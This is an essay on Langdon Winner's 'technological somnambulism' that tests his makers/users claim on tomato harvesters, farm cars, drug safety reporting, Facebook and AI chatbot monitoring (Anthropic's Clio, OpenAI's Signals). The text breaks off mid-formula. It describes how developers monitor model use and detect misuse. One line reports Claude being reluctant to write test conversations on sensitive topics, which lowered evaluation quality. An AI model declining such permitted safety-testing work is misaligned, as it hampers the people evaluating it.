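# Langdon Winner on Technology Makers and Users: Does His Claim Describe Frontier AI Developers?

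## What did Winner say about makers and users?

Langdon Winner (born 1944) is an American political theorist who studies the politics of technology and has taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute since 1985. In *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), he argued that modern societies change the conditions of everyday life through technology without examining what they are doing. He called this technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He attributed it partly to people's habit of treating every question about technology as a question about either making or use, which leaves out how a technology changes the life around it. A version of the essay became the first chapter of his book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986).

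A popular encyclopedia summary of the essay turns this habit of thought into a fact about two groups of people. According to the summary, those who make technology are separate from those who use it, and because of this separation little research goes into effects. The claim has an obvious modern application to frontier AI developers, the few companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Hundreds of millions of people use what they release. Before judging whether the claim fits these companies, it helps to know how much of it is Winner's. An "effect" here means a change in people, institutions or habits that follows from a technology. The disappearance of pedestrians from a street is an effect of cars, whereas a count of car journeys is only a record of use.

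### From faith in progress to sleepwalking

Winner opens with the astronaut John Glenn, who orbited the earth in 1962 and felt that he had seen it all before, because he had trained for months in simulators. He then says of the philosophy of technology that "there really isn't one", which he finds puzzling in a society so committed to machinery. His evidence is modest. The eight-volume *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* had no entry under "technology", and he found little of lasting substance among the more than a thousand books and articles in the standard bibliography. When he asked engineers for the founding principles of their discipline, they did not understand the question. This harsh verdict fits poorly with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, which describes a discipline that emerged gradually over the past century and a half and dealt mostly with technology's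 meaning for society and culture. But Winner's explanation of the neglect does not depend on the state of philosophy departments, because he considers nearly everyone a sleepwalker.

He gives two reasons for the neglect. One is the hold that the idea of progress has had on social thought throughout the industrial age. People take it for granted that new machines, techniques and chemicals improve human life, so they have little reason to ask what else these will do. Recurring environmental and social damage has rarely shaken this belief. Candidates for public office, he adds, still have to profess confidence that the next wave of innovation will do good.

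The other reason is that the human relationship with technical things looks too obvious to need study. Conventional opinion divides it into making and use. Making covers how things work and how to keep them working. The conventional view is that these questions belong to inventors, technicians, engineers and repairmen, and that nobody else has much interest in the materials or procedures involved. Use covers tools and what people do with them, which is thought to be straightforward. A person picks up a telephone, talks, and puts it down; a passenger boards an aeroplane in one place and gets off in another. On this view, people use a tool now and then, it serves its purpose, and they are unchanged by it, which Winner calls "occasional, limited, and nonproblematic interaction".

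The language of use also includes moral terms. A person can use a knife to slice bread or to stab a passer-by, so people praise or blame the user and treat the knife as neutral. If only practitioners are interested in making, if use is a series of harmless episodes with a neutral object, and if every question about technology is about making or use, then nobody has a reason to ask how technologies structure human activity.

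Winner disputes the premise about use. A robot on a factory floor raises output, but it often changes production so much that "work" means something different there. A new medical instrument changes what doctors do and how people think about being ill. Winner learned this himself when a student came to him on the day term papers were due and said his essay had crashed. Winner thought he meant that the argument had failed, but the student meant that the shared computer holding the text had gone down. They then had to decide what counts as an excuse in such a case, and they could not get a rule from either a technician's knowledge of the machine or the student's purpose in using it.

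This is thin evidence for a general habit of mind. Winner cites no survey in the essay of what people believe about technology and quotes nobody who holds the conventional view. He infers that view from how people talk every day about using tools well or badly. A reader can accept all his examples of altered lives and still doubt his diagnosis that two mental categories explain why so few people discussed those changes.

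Winner's most developed example is of two neighbours travelling in the same direction along a street, one walking and the other driving. The walker can stop at a shop window, speak to people or pick a flower. The driver must above all avoid hitting anything, so the street becomes a field of obstacles to him. He sees his friend and wants to invite him to dinner, so he slows down, sounds the horn, lowers the window and shouts. The pedestrian is startled and cannot make out the words. A car behind begins to honk, and the driver moves on. The car worked as its makers intended and the driver used it for an innocent purpose, but an ordinary courtesy became hard to perform.

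Winner extends the case to whole cities. In places such as Los Angeles, where the layout and social habits assume that everyone drives, walking can look suspicious. He mentions a man whom San Diego police repeatedly arrested for taking long walks at night, and who won his case in the US Supreme Court. Winner writes that knowing how manufacturers build cars, how cars run and how people use them does little to explain how cars affect the texture of modern life, and that knowing traffic law and transport policy adds little more. Someone could therefore know everything that makers and users know and still miss the effect.

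Winner says people ask whether a new device serves a need, outperforms its predecessor, makes a profit or offers a convenience. They discover the broader meaning of the choice later and call it "side effects". Winner compares this to entering a series of social contracts and learning the terms after signing.

Winner rejects technological determinism, the view that technology is the basic cause of social change and that people can only sit back and watch. He thinks it does no justice to the real choices that arise during that change. He had drawn the same contrast earlier, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). There he described new technologies as parts of an evolving constitution, and he compared the public's silence about them to the founding fathers sleeping through the Philadelphia convention of 1787. He also wrote that sleepwalking is equally common on the political left, right and centre.

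### Forms of life

The phrase in the essay's title comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that speaking a language is part of an activity, or of a form of life. He was arguing against philosophers who treated language as chiefly a matter of naming things, when people also use words to give orders, guess riddles and make up stories. Winner borrows the term because it is suggestive, and leaves aside the dispute over what Wittgenstein meant by it. Winner thinks the tool-and-use picture of technology is as narrow as the naming picture of language. People pick up telephones and put them down, but their world also changes until they can scarcely imagine life without telephones. Often a technological system will not work until people change their behaviour to suit it.

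Television is Winner's most telling example about makers and users. He writes that none of the people who perfected television in its early years, and few of those who brought a set home, intended it as a universal babysitter, yet that became one of its most common functions. Anyone who predicted in the 1930s that people would watch seven hours a day would have been laughed at, but by the time Winner wrote, surveys reported that Americans did. Winner answers the objection that anyone can switch the set off by saying that this is true only in a trivial sense. Television has become the usual topic of conversation at work and at school, so a person who turns off the set still lives among viewers.

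Neither the engineers who developed television nor the people who bought sets foresaw its use as a babysitter. Parents had both the children and the television at home, but if Winner is right, being so close to the effect did not lead them to examine it.

Winner does not think every invention works like this. Some are more or less innocuous, many bring only trivial changes, and most of what looks new is a variation on an old pattern. Cartoons, for example, are a newer way to keep children occupied. But when the change is substantial and society is investing heavily in it, he thinks it is worth asking in advance what institutions and human experiences are being designed along with the machines.

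By the end of the essay, Winner is using "making" in a broader sense. He asks what kind of world we are making as we make things work, and his "we" includes users and everyone else whose daily activity keeps the arrangements going. Schraube (2021), in *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics*, describes this idea as a single arc of action in which people create the artifact and the artifact re-creates people. Schraube, a psychologist and long-standing collaborator of Winner's, thinks that modern societies have increasingly lost control of the later part of the arc. He describes a gap between human beings in general and their products, and does not distinguish engineers from customers.

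### The encyclopedia version

The encyclopedia's editors list three causes of technological somnambulism in their summary: people see technologies as tools they can put down, the makers of technology are separate from its users, and technologies create new worlds by rearranging familiar things. The editors say the separation of makers from users leads to little thought and research about technology's effects. Zappa's (2018) slides for a talk in Salzburg, *Strategies for reimagining the future*, attribute the editors' sentences about tools to Winner himself.

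The claim about separation has some basis in the essay. Winner says that people regard making as the fascination of certain persons in certain occupations, and he mentions "those not directly involved". But he is describing what "we tend to think", a conventional view that he attacks. He says this view divides "the range of possible concerns about technology". The encyclopedia's editors instead describe a division between people. They also add research to the list of what is lacking, whereas Winner complained of a lack of reflection.

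That addition is hard to reconcile with what Winner says elsewhere, because he did not see a shortage of research as the problem. The essay next discusses social scientists who study the impacts of technology, though he thinks they arrive too late. In a 2020 prize speech, which he published as *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (2021), he recalled that the US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, had supported hundreds of studies. The office was still doing that work when his essay appeared. He also complained of a "growing mountain of books and articles" about today's technology giants that explain what has happened and leave people powerless to do much about it.

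Other readers have summarised the essay without mentioning separate groups. In the 2014 anthology *Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, the editorial summary printed with Winner's essay lists beliefs in the neutrality of technology and in technological determinism among the reasons for the sleepwalking. In notes titled *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a lecturer writes that we create, adopt and use technologies without considering their effects on us, using the same "we" for makers and users.

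The difference matters because it determines the remedy. If distance between the two groups hides effects, better contact should reveal them, through complaint lines, user surveys or automatic reports from the product. If the problem lies in which questions people think are worth asking, a company's staff could watch every keystroke and still classify what they saw only as use, whether good or bad, popular or unpopular.

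### Three readings of the split

The claim that technology suffers from a split between making and use can mean a split in attention, knowledge or responsibility, and each version of the claim needs its own evidence.

In the essay, Winner describes a split in attention in which nobody asks about effects because the available categories have no place for them. He repeats the point in the book's next chapter, where the examples include a mechanical tomato harvester, warning that a moral language confined to tools and uses keeps people from seeing the meaning of designs. He finds a similar problem among scholars of technology. According to AcaWiki's summary *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, his later critique of social constructivism (a school that explains technologies by the social groups that shaped them) charged these researchers with almost completely ignoring the consequences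 of technical choices. Because they studied technology for a living, a lack of contact between manufacturers and customers is a poor explanation of their neglect.

Studies alone would not refute the attention reading, since Winner knew of a bibliography with a thousand items and kept his view. But if a defender could dismiss each new study as the wrong sort, nothing could ever count against the claim. Decisions are a fairer test. The attention reading is false of people who approve, fund or adopt a technology if they regularly ask beforehand how it will change habits, roles and institutions, and the answers sometimes change what they do. Winner's explanation would also be weaker if people who had given up the two headings still ignored effects for another reason, such as the expense of looking or the risk that the answers would hurt sales.

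A split in knowledge would mean that builders do not learn of their technology's effects. This reading is closest to the encyclopedia version, but it is a reconstruction. Winner wrote at length about divided knowledge in *Autonomous Technology*, but there he mostly described the public's ignorance of how technology works. In his account, the finished product reaches the public while the knowledge behind it stays with specialists, until society consists of people who cannot design, build, repair or even operate most of the devices their lives depend on. Specialists are in the same position outside their own fields.

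One case in that book does show an organisation failing to learn what its own technology was doing. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analysis concluded that, as of July 1966, American bombing of North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. The military had good counts of the bridges, roads and railway tracks it had destroyed, but nobody had systematically connected those counts with the campaign's purpose, which was to reduce the enemy's ability and will to go on fighting. In the terms used above, the planners had records of use but no knowledge of the effect. But the failure arose from fragmented analysis within the organisation doing the bombing, not from distance between the aircraft's manufacturers and its crews.

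Evidence that builders receive prompt and accurate news of a technology's effects, not just counts of its use, would count against the knowledge reading. So would a finding that effects are just as obscure when makers and users are the same people, such as programmers who write their own tools, because if separation caused the obscurity, removing it should help. Television is already some evidence against this reading, since few buyers had its use as a babysitter in mind either.

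A split in responsibility would mean that nobody has the job of examining effects and acting on them. Winner offers more support for this idea, most of it outside the passage on making and use. In *Autonomous Technology* he discusses Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* at length, reading it as the story of a maker who brings something powerful to life, flees the laboratory and makes no arrangement for its place among people. He then says that Victor Frankenstein's problems have become those of a whole culture. In the same book he says that a major shortcoming of modern technologies is that the people they affect have little or no control over their design or operation. He ends the 1986 chapter by calling on everyone to admit responsibility for the world they are making.

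Winner's most direct statement comes from his 1992 essay "Citizen Virtues in a Technological Order", which *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities* (2019), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, quotes at length. He wrote that often no person or organisation has clear authority to make the decisions that matter, and that there may be no defined channels for raising the moral issues. Philosophers who step in as "values experts" then give advice with no community to receive it. An earlier post on the same blog, *Langdon Winner On the Separation of Technology and Politics* (2014), interprets him as saying that the problem is a lack of political structures that might put thinking about technology into action, and not necessarily a lack of such thinking. Responsibility is certainly a theme of Winner's, but he thought the missing party was a democratic public, and an official inside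 a company would not fill that role. A claim about which employee or regulator answers for a product's effects is again a reconstruction.

Refuting the responsibility reading would require finding a person or body with a stated duty to examine effects, the power to change the product, and a record of using that power. A duty alone is not enough. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, had a duty to study and advise, but Winner, who regrets its abolition, concedes that it was never especially consequential.

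### Terms for the AI case

Testing these readings on AI companies requires some technical terms. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and only slightly from rules a programmer wrote. In training, a computer runs the model on large quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a contracted cloud company controls, so the developer can change or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot monitor or control the copies. Many people use a model through a deployer, an organisation that builds a developer's model into its own product or work. Usage telemetry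 is data that a company collects automatically about how people use its released system, such as how long they stay or how often they return. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a system to different groups of users and compares the results, such as whether users of the new version return more often the following week.

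## Does separating makers from users leave effects unstudied in other technologies?

The encyclopedia's claim is about technology in general, so it can be tested on older technologies before AI. If a technology's effects were well studied even though its makers were remote from its users, then separation is not sufficient to keep effects unexamined. Nor is it necessary if effects went unexamined in a technology whose users also made it.

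### People who neither make nor use

In the second chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner describes the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards. In one pass along a row, the machine cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and loads it into containers that hold up to 25 tons. Hand-pickers used to go through a field three or four times, taking only the ripe tomatoes. Because the machine handles fruit roughly, breeders produced a tougher but less tasty tomato. Harvesting by machine cost about five to seven dollars a ton less than harvesting by hand.

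A harvester cost more than $50,000, however, and only a large farm could justify the expense. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Total production rose in the same period, so the average grower was producing more than six times as much. Winner also gives an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs in the industry by the late 1970s. It is hard to say how much of the fall in growers was due to the harvester alone, because the supply of labour also changed. At the end of 1964 the United States government closed the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms on temporary contracts, so growers would have had trouble finding pickers in any case.

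Winner does not think anybody planned this. Elsewhere in the chapter he describes how Cyrus McCormick II, a Chicago manufacturer, installed moulding machines in the 1880s to get rid of a union, although they made worse castings at a higher cost. By contrast, William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the harvester controversy, concluded that the harvester's developers did not want to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a decades-old pattern in which research at public agricultural colleges tended to favour large agribusiness.

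If he is right about that pattern, the harvester is poor evidence for the encyclopedia's claim. Its makers worked in the interest of the big growers who would use it. The machine harmed pickers and small farmers, who neither designed nor bought it, so a survey of customers would not have reached them.

Their complaint reached the university through a lawsuit. California Rural Legal Assistance, acting for farm workers and others, accused the university of spending public money on projects that helped a few private interests and harmed everyone else in rural California. The university answered that accepting this argument would mean giving up all research with any practical application. A trial judge later ordered the university to set up a procedure for considering small farmers' interests in some of its federally funded research, but a state appeal court overturned the order in 1989. By then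 outsiders had studied the harvester's effects in some detail, but they had done so after most of the growers had gone.

### Users who act as makers

Many scholars doubt that makers and users are as separate as the claim requires. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, examined what American farm families did with the car in the early twentieth century. Pinch had helped found the social construction of technology, the approach that Winner attacked for neglecting consequences. According to this approach, different groups understand a new device differently, and its design settles when one version comes to dominate. Kline and Pinch added that users can reopen questions about a device's meaning and design after the design has settled.

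In 1903 a Kansas farmer, George Schmidt, advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to jack up a car's back axle and run a belt from one wheel to drive a corn sheller, saw or pump. Other farmers ran washing machines this way, and one rancher used a Cadillac to shear sheep. In 1915 tax assessors in Maine could not decide whether one man's car was a pleasure vehicle or agricultural machinery. In a later oral history project, seven of 23 New York farm families remembered that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, a pickup truck or a source of power.

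The manufacturers knew about this early on. When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them in 1906, six firmly opposed the practice, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential gear. Other firms sold kits that took power from the car without harming the gear, and Kline and Pinch counted 22 companies that made kits for turning a car into a tractor. Ford's magazine printed stories about farm uses for years, but in 1916 the company told its dealers they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars. By 1918 it had its own tractor and truck to sell and was warning that alterations would void the warranty.

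So manufacturers did learn what farm people did with cars, and they changed what they made as a result. But the effect on farm women's work was harder to see, even for people who lived with it. In 1919 an Ohio man wrote to the *Rural New Yorker* about a farm woman who left dinner in an insulated cooker, drove 41 miles to see her daughter in Cleveland, went shopping and got home in time to serve a late supper. The car also let her deliver butter and eggs without skimping on the housework. He seems to have meant this as praise for the car. But it also shows that she could now fit more work into the day, which Kline and Pinch take as a clue to why the car did not give farm women more leisure.

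Other rural people did see a large effect coming. Early hostility to the car was mostly about bolting horses and dead chickens, and in 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped 13 cars. Later critics complained that families who could drive to town would abandon the local school, store and church, which depended on families travelling no farther than a horse and buggy could take them. According to Kline and Pinch, this complaint eventually disappeared because the countryside had changed in the way the critics feared. Legislators could make drivers slow down for a frightened horse, but that did nothing to keep a congregation together, and the critics could not prevent the change they had foreseen.

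In a chapter on "lead users" in *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel (2005) argues that users often develop and modify products, as the farmers did, and that their work is important. Lead users have a need before most of the market does and expect to gain a great deal from solving it, so they often build something themselves. In the surveys he collects, between a tenth and nearly two-fifths of users had developed or modified a product. He warns that innovators may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about innovation, and that the surveys covered users who cared a lot about the product. The share among ordinary customers is probably lower.

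Oudshoorn and Pinch (2003), in the *Introduction* to their collection *How Users Matter*, go further, arguing that users shape technology in every phase from design to implementation. According to the Social Science Research Council's page on the book, some of its essays argue that resistance and non-use can be crucial to a technology's later improvement, as with the telephone in rural America. Another essay follows a company that designed separate shavers for men and women. It made the "Ladyshave" for customers it assumed were afraid of technology, so users influenced that design only as the designers imagined them.

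These studies are strong evidence against a sharp division between makers and users, but they contain much less about whether anyone examined the technology's effects. A farmer who runs a belt from a car wheel to a saw wants to know whether the saw will turn, which is still a question about making and use in Winner's sense.

### Winner's reply to the constructivists

Winner had already complained about this gap in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), which grew out of an address he gave at a 1991 conference in Puerto Rico (Aibar 1996, *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*). The philosopher Philip Brey divides Winner's argument into four criticisms of constructivists. First, they neglect the consequences of technology. Second, they recognise the groups that help to construct a technology but overlook the people it affects who had no say. Third, they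 concentrate on the manoeuvres of the groups directly involved and so miss deeper cultural and intellectual origins of technical choices. Fourth, they avoid taking a moral or political position.

Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, judged these criticisms mostly accurate for the time when Winner made them. But he thought that only the one about deeper origins was an objection to the constructivists' method, and that the others were about the narrowness of their subject. A historian can explain why one bicycle design beat another without studying how bicycles affected courtship. Brey, writing six years after Winner's article first appeared, also noticed that more constructivists had begun to consider consequences, although this was still not their main concern.

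Kline and Pinch answer Winner in a footnote. They say that members of a group that shares a view of a technology also have other things in common, such as being women or African Americans, so a historian can look for people whom others have pushed aside. Their own work on farm women is a fair example. Tomato pickers would be harder to include, because the harvester affected them by making them unnecessary, whereas farm women drove cars and used them to power washing machines.

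### The view from inside a company

Farmers who could repair their own machines may be a poor guide to industries whose products few customers can repair. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for 20 years in a multinational technology company, found the boundary between production and use much harder to cross. In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) agrees that no distinct line separates design from use. Designers need to know the particular setting where people will use a system. The people who adopt it then have to configure, customise and maintain it before it is useful to them, and she counts this as design work.

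Yet she and her colleagues in research and development were cut off from the places where people used the company's technology. She calls the resulting attitude "design from nowhere". Designers deliver solutions to users, though nobody can locate either group, and the company hopes to sell the same product everywhere. Teams use stand-ins for "the user" so they can keep designing without meeting one. They also become absorbed in their own profession and employer, and hear little from anyone who might seriously challenge how they work. Designers who see themselves as the creators of separate objects lose sight of the other people who help make a system work, and it becomes hard to say who is responsible for what.

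Suchman's account is the best support here for the idea that separation keeps builders ignorant, though it rests on her experience and on theory, not on a comparison of companies. She says the boundary depends on an assumption that technical expertise is all the knowledge anyone needs to produce a new technology. If so, distance alone does not explain why people inside the company neglected the world of use, because they kept that distance partly out of a belief that they had little to learn there. This is closer to Winner's own argument about habits of thought than to the encyclopedia's version.

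### Distance with a duty to report

Drug companies have little direct contact with the people who take their products. Doctors prescribe the drugs, pharmacists dispense them, and the chemists who designed them may never meet a patient. Yet drugs are among the most closely monitored products in the world, largely because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before manufacturers withdrew it in the early 1960s. Governments responded with laws and reporting schemes, including a 1962 American law and Britain's Yellow Card scheme of 1964.

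Monitoring after approval is necessary because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If each patient has a probability p of a reaction, the chance that none of n patients has one is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no reactions is therefore compatible with a risk of about one in 1,000, or about a thousand cases if a million people took the drug.

In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected drug reaction to the company or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reporting is usually voluntary for them, but the company must tell the FDA within 15 days about any reported reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label, and it must send regular summaries of the other reports. The FDA puts the reports into a database and looks for reactions that turn up more often with one drug than with others. Suppose that 2%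 of the reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs. That fourfold difference is a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the drug damages the liver. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order further studies of a drug already on sale and changes to its label.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that reporting schemes typically missed 94% of reactions. Regulators also cannot calculate a drug's risk from the reports alone, because the reports do not include how many people took it without trouble. And if a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, a doctor has little reason to suspect the drug when a patient falls ill.

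Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, is the standard example. An early trial found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those on an older painkiller, and Merck argued that the older drug was protecting the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a controlled trial compared it with a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported the trial's results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 1,287 patients on the drug and 26 among 1,299 on the placebo. Scattered reports from doctors could not have settled the question as this trial did, since many older patients have heart attacks anyway.

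The law also limits which effects companies must report. A reporting form has room for a rash or a stroke, but not for a change in what people regard as an illness, which is the sort of effect Winner had in mind when he wrote about new medical instruments. Sociologists study such changes under the name of medicalisation. Drug monitoring is therefore good evidence that remote makers can learn of injuries when the law obliges them to, but much weaker evidence that anyone will ask how a product changes ordinary life.

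### Closeness without disclosure

Facebook was in nearly the opposite position. It recorded what people clicked, shared and commented on, and it could change the product for everyone within days. It also employed researchers to ask users how the product affected them. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing *The Facebook Files*, a series based on internal documents, many of which came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager. A 2019 slide from the company's research on Instagram, which it owned, read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

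The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that some of the research drew on as few as 40 teenagers. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, girls who struggled with them were more likely to say that Instagram made things better than worse. These objections have some merit. A girl's opinion about why she feels bad does not measure how the app affected her, and the survey had no comparison group of girls who stayed off Instagram. But outside researchers could not assess the evidence or Facebook's objections until someone leaked the research.

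The documents also covered the news feed. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts likely to attract comments and reshares, and its own researchers later warned that the change was rewarding angry and misleading material. According to the *Journal*, an employee reported in an April 2020 memo that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not introduce one proposed remedy if it significantly reduced the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase. Facebook had therefore studied the effects, and the findings had reached Zuckerberg, who could act on them. The researchers' job was to find out what the product did, but they could not decide how to respond or whether to tell anyone else.

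### Is separation necessary or sufficient?

The drug industry shows that separating makers from users is not enough to leave effects unstudied, at least when the effect is an injury that a doctor can recognise. The rural car is better evidence than Facebook that effects can go unstudied without that separation. Farm families used the car, rebuilt it and lived with the results, yet a neighbour could describe a woman's longer list of tasks without noticing that it was longer. Facebook's staff did examine some of its effects, so that case shows instead that the public can remain ignorant of effects the maker has studied.

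Distance between makers and users can still make neglect more likely. Winner mentions the buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing that kept many disabled Americans out of public life, which he attributes more to long neglect than to anyone's intention. In the 1970s disabled people organised and made the problem public, and designers then changed a wide range of things. The encyclopedia's version fits this case fairly well, since designers had overlooked people whose needs were easy to discover by asking. But the tomato pickers and small farmers also organised, found lawyers and explained what the harvester had done to them, and the appeal court still left the university free to carry on as before, whereas disabled Americans gained laws that required builders and transport authorities to accommodate them.

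## What do AI developers see of their systems in use?

A company that hosts a chatbot can watch its product in use far more closely than a carmaker or a drug company can, because every question put to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer controls or rents. A carmaker in 1906 could not see a farmer run a belt from his car's back axle to power machinery. The premise that AI developers lack feedback channels is therefore false for hosted models. How much they learn about their models' effects is less certain, because they mostly collect records of use, and they see less once other companies build the model into their own products.

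### Logs, ratings, tests and complaints

The basic source is the developer's log, which records each message and reply with the time and the account. Somebody with the log could reconstruct a whole conversation, but hardly anyone does. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to analyse conversations with its model, Claude. It explains that people tell chatbots private things, that reading conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and that users send millions of messages a day. Programs do most of the reading, though a small number of Anthropic's employees may open conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the company's rules.

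Users can also rate an answer, add a comment or report a bug. Staff can read these conversations more freely because the user chose to send them. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), for example, used Claude to sort emotional conversations into types, and its appendix describes a test of whether people would sort them the same way. Three people labelled 100 conversations that users had submitted as feedback or bug reports, and agreed with Claude about the type 84.3% of the time. Such reports are valuable, but they come from people who noticed a problem or felt strongly about an answer, and someone who is happy with bad advice has no reason to report it.

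A/B tests are the only routine way developers measure cause and effect. The company randomly assigns users to each version, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the version. With a million users in each group, a company can reliably detect a change of about a fifth of a percentage point in the share who return the following week. This helps product teams decide which version to keep, but it doesn't show how using the chatbot compares with not using one. The tests also usually measure only what happens inside the product, so a company could run thousands of them without learning whether its users had become worse at writing their own letters.

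Developers also look for misuse. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of harm, and can block a reply or close an account based on the scores. The scores lead directly to a decision, though usually one about a user.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations. Clio samples conversations and extracts several attributes, called facets, from each one. An ordinary program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the task, a model reads the conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out names and other private details.

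Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places summaries with similar meanings close together. Clio then groups the embeddings using a standard method called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which may be in the thousands. The program places k centres, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The aim is to minimise the sum of ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖² over all conversations, where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ(i) is the centre of its group.

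Claude next reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for the group. It also gathers the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to the smaller groups. Analysts see the result as a map or a tree and can colour the map by another facet, such as how often Claude refused a request.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. One person pasted in a multiple-choice question about the colonists' complaints against England, marked as worth one point. Clio summarised this as a request to answer multiple-choice questions about history and grouped it with other requests to answer or write such questions. The top-level category was help with academic writing, research and educational content. These labels are accurate, but the point value suggests that somebody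 was having a chatbot do a school quiz, which an analyst could not guess from the top-level category. No label at any level could show whether that person learned any history.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private information out of both the first summary and each group's description. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Finally, a model reads the finished descriptions and removes groups that still contain private information, including details that could identify a small business or a village of 100 people. When Anthropic checked Clio on 5,000 real conversations, it found no private data in the groups that reached analysts.

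Because of the size limit, Clio will leave out a rare but serious consequence if it appears in only a few conversations, whereas a drug regulator can follow up a handful of striking reports. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the size limits and the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, which Claude had written on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right one of 20 headings, compared with 5% for guessing. On a set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84% across 18 headings. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of this drop to Claude's reluctance to write good test conversations on those subjects. Staff also reviewed 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate, with most of the errors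 in long conversations that covered several topics. The smaller check on real conversations is more persuasive, because the artificial test may overstate Clio's accuracy by having Claude sort text that Claude had written.

These tests measure whether Clio can tell what a conversation was about. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show what people do after the conversation. In the 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic's researchers tried to get a little closer by comparing the mood of a user's first three messages with that of the last three. Conversations typically ended slightly more positively than they began, although the most common result was no change. A better mood at the end of a conversation does not rule out greater loneliness a month later.

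Clio has clearly helped Anthropic detect misuse. It revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None broke a rule in any single conversation, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. Clio also helped staff find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. When Anthropic compared Clio's results with those of its existing classifiers, it found that the classifiers had been flagging the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters as dangerous and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

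These successes fit easily into the conventional view that Winner attacked, in which a neutral tool has good and bad users. Anthropic has sometimes searched more broadly. After it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of that version's conversations to look for harms that nobody had predicted, and staff used the results to refine the company's safeguards. Anthropic was looking for consequences in this case, but only for harms visible in a transcript. Expense is not a good reason to avoid such searches, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

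### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI publishes regular figures on ChatGPT use under the name Signals. When it launched the series in February, the company said that workers, teachers and governments were basing decisions about AI on anecdotes (OpenAI, 2026). It aimed to measure who uses ChatGPT, where, and for what.

According to its guide to the first release, OpenAI produces the figures from a sample of 100,000 messages a month, starting from July 2024. The messages come from personal accounts whose owners gave their age as 18 or over, excluding anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI gives each message a weight of at most 1.5 so that each day counts in proportion to its traffic.

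Software removes personal details from the messages, which no researcher reads. A language model then answers set questions about each message, taking into account the messages before it. One question is whether the message is probably part of somebody's job. The model's instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The model also chooses a topic and classifies whether the user is asking for information, asking ChatGPT to do something, or just expressing a thought.

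OpenAI counts the messages in each category and adds random noise to the counts before converting them into percentages. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer about a single message from the published tables. Let D be the messages and D′ the same messages with one removed. For any set of possible results S, the method guarantees that

P(results from D are in S) ≤ e^ε × P(results from D′ are in S) + δ.

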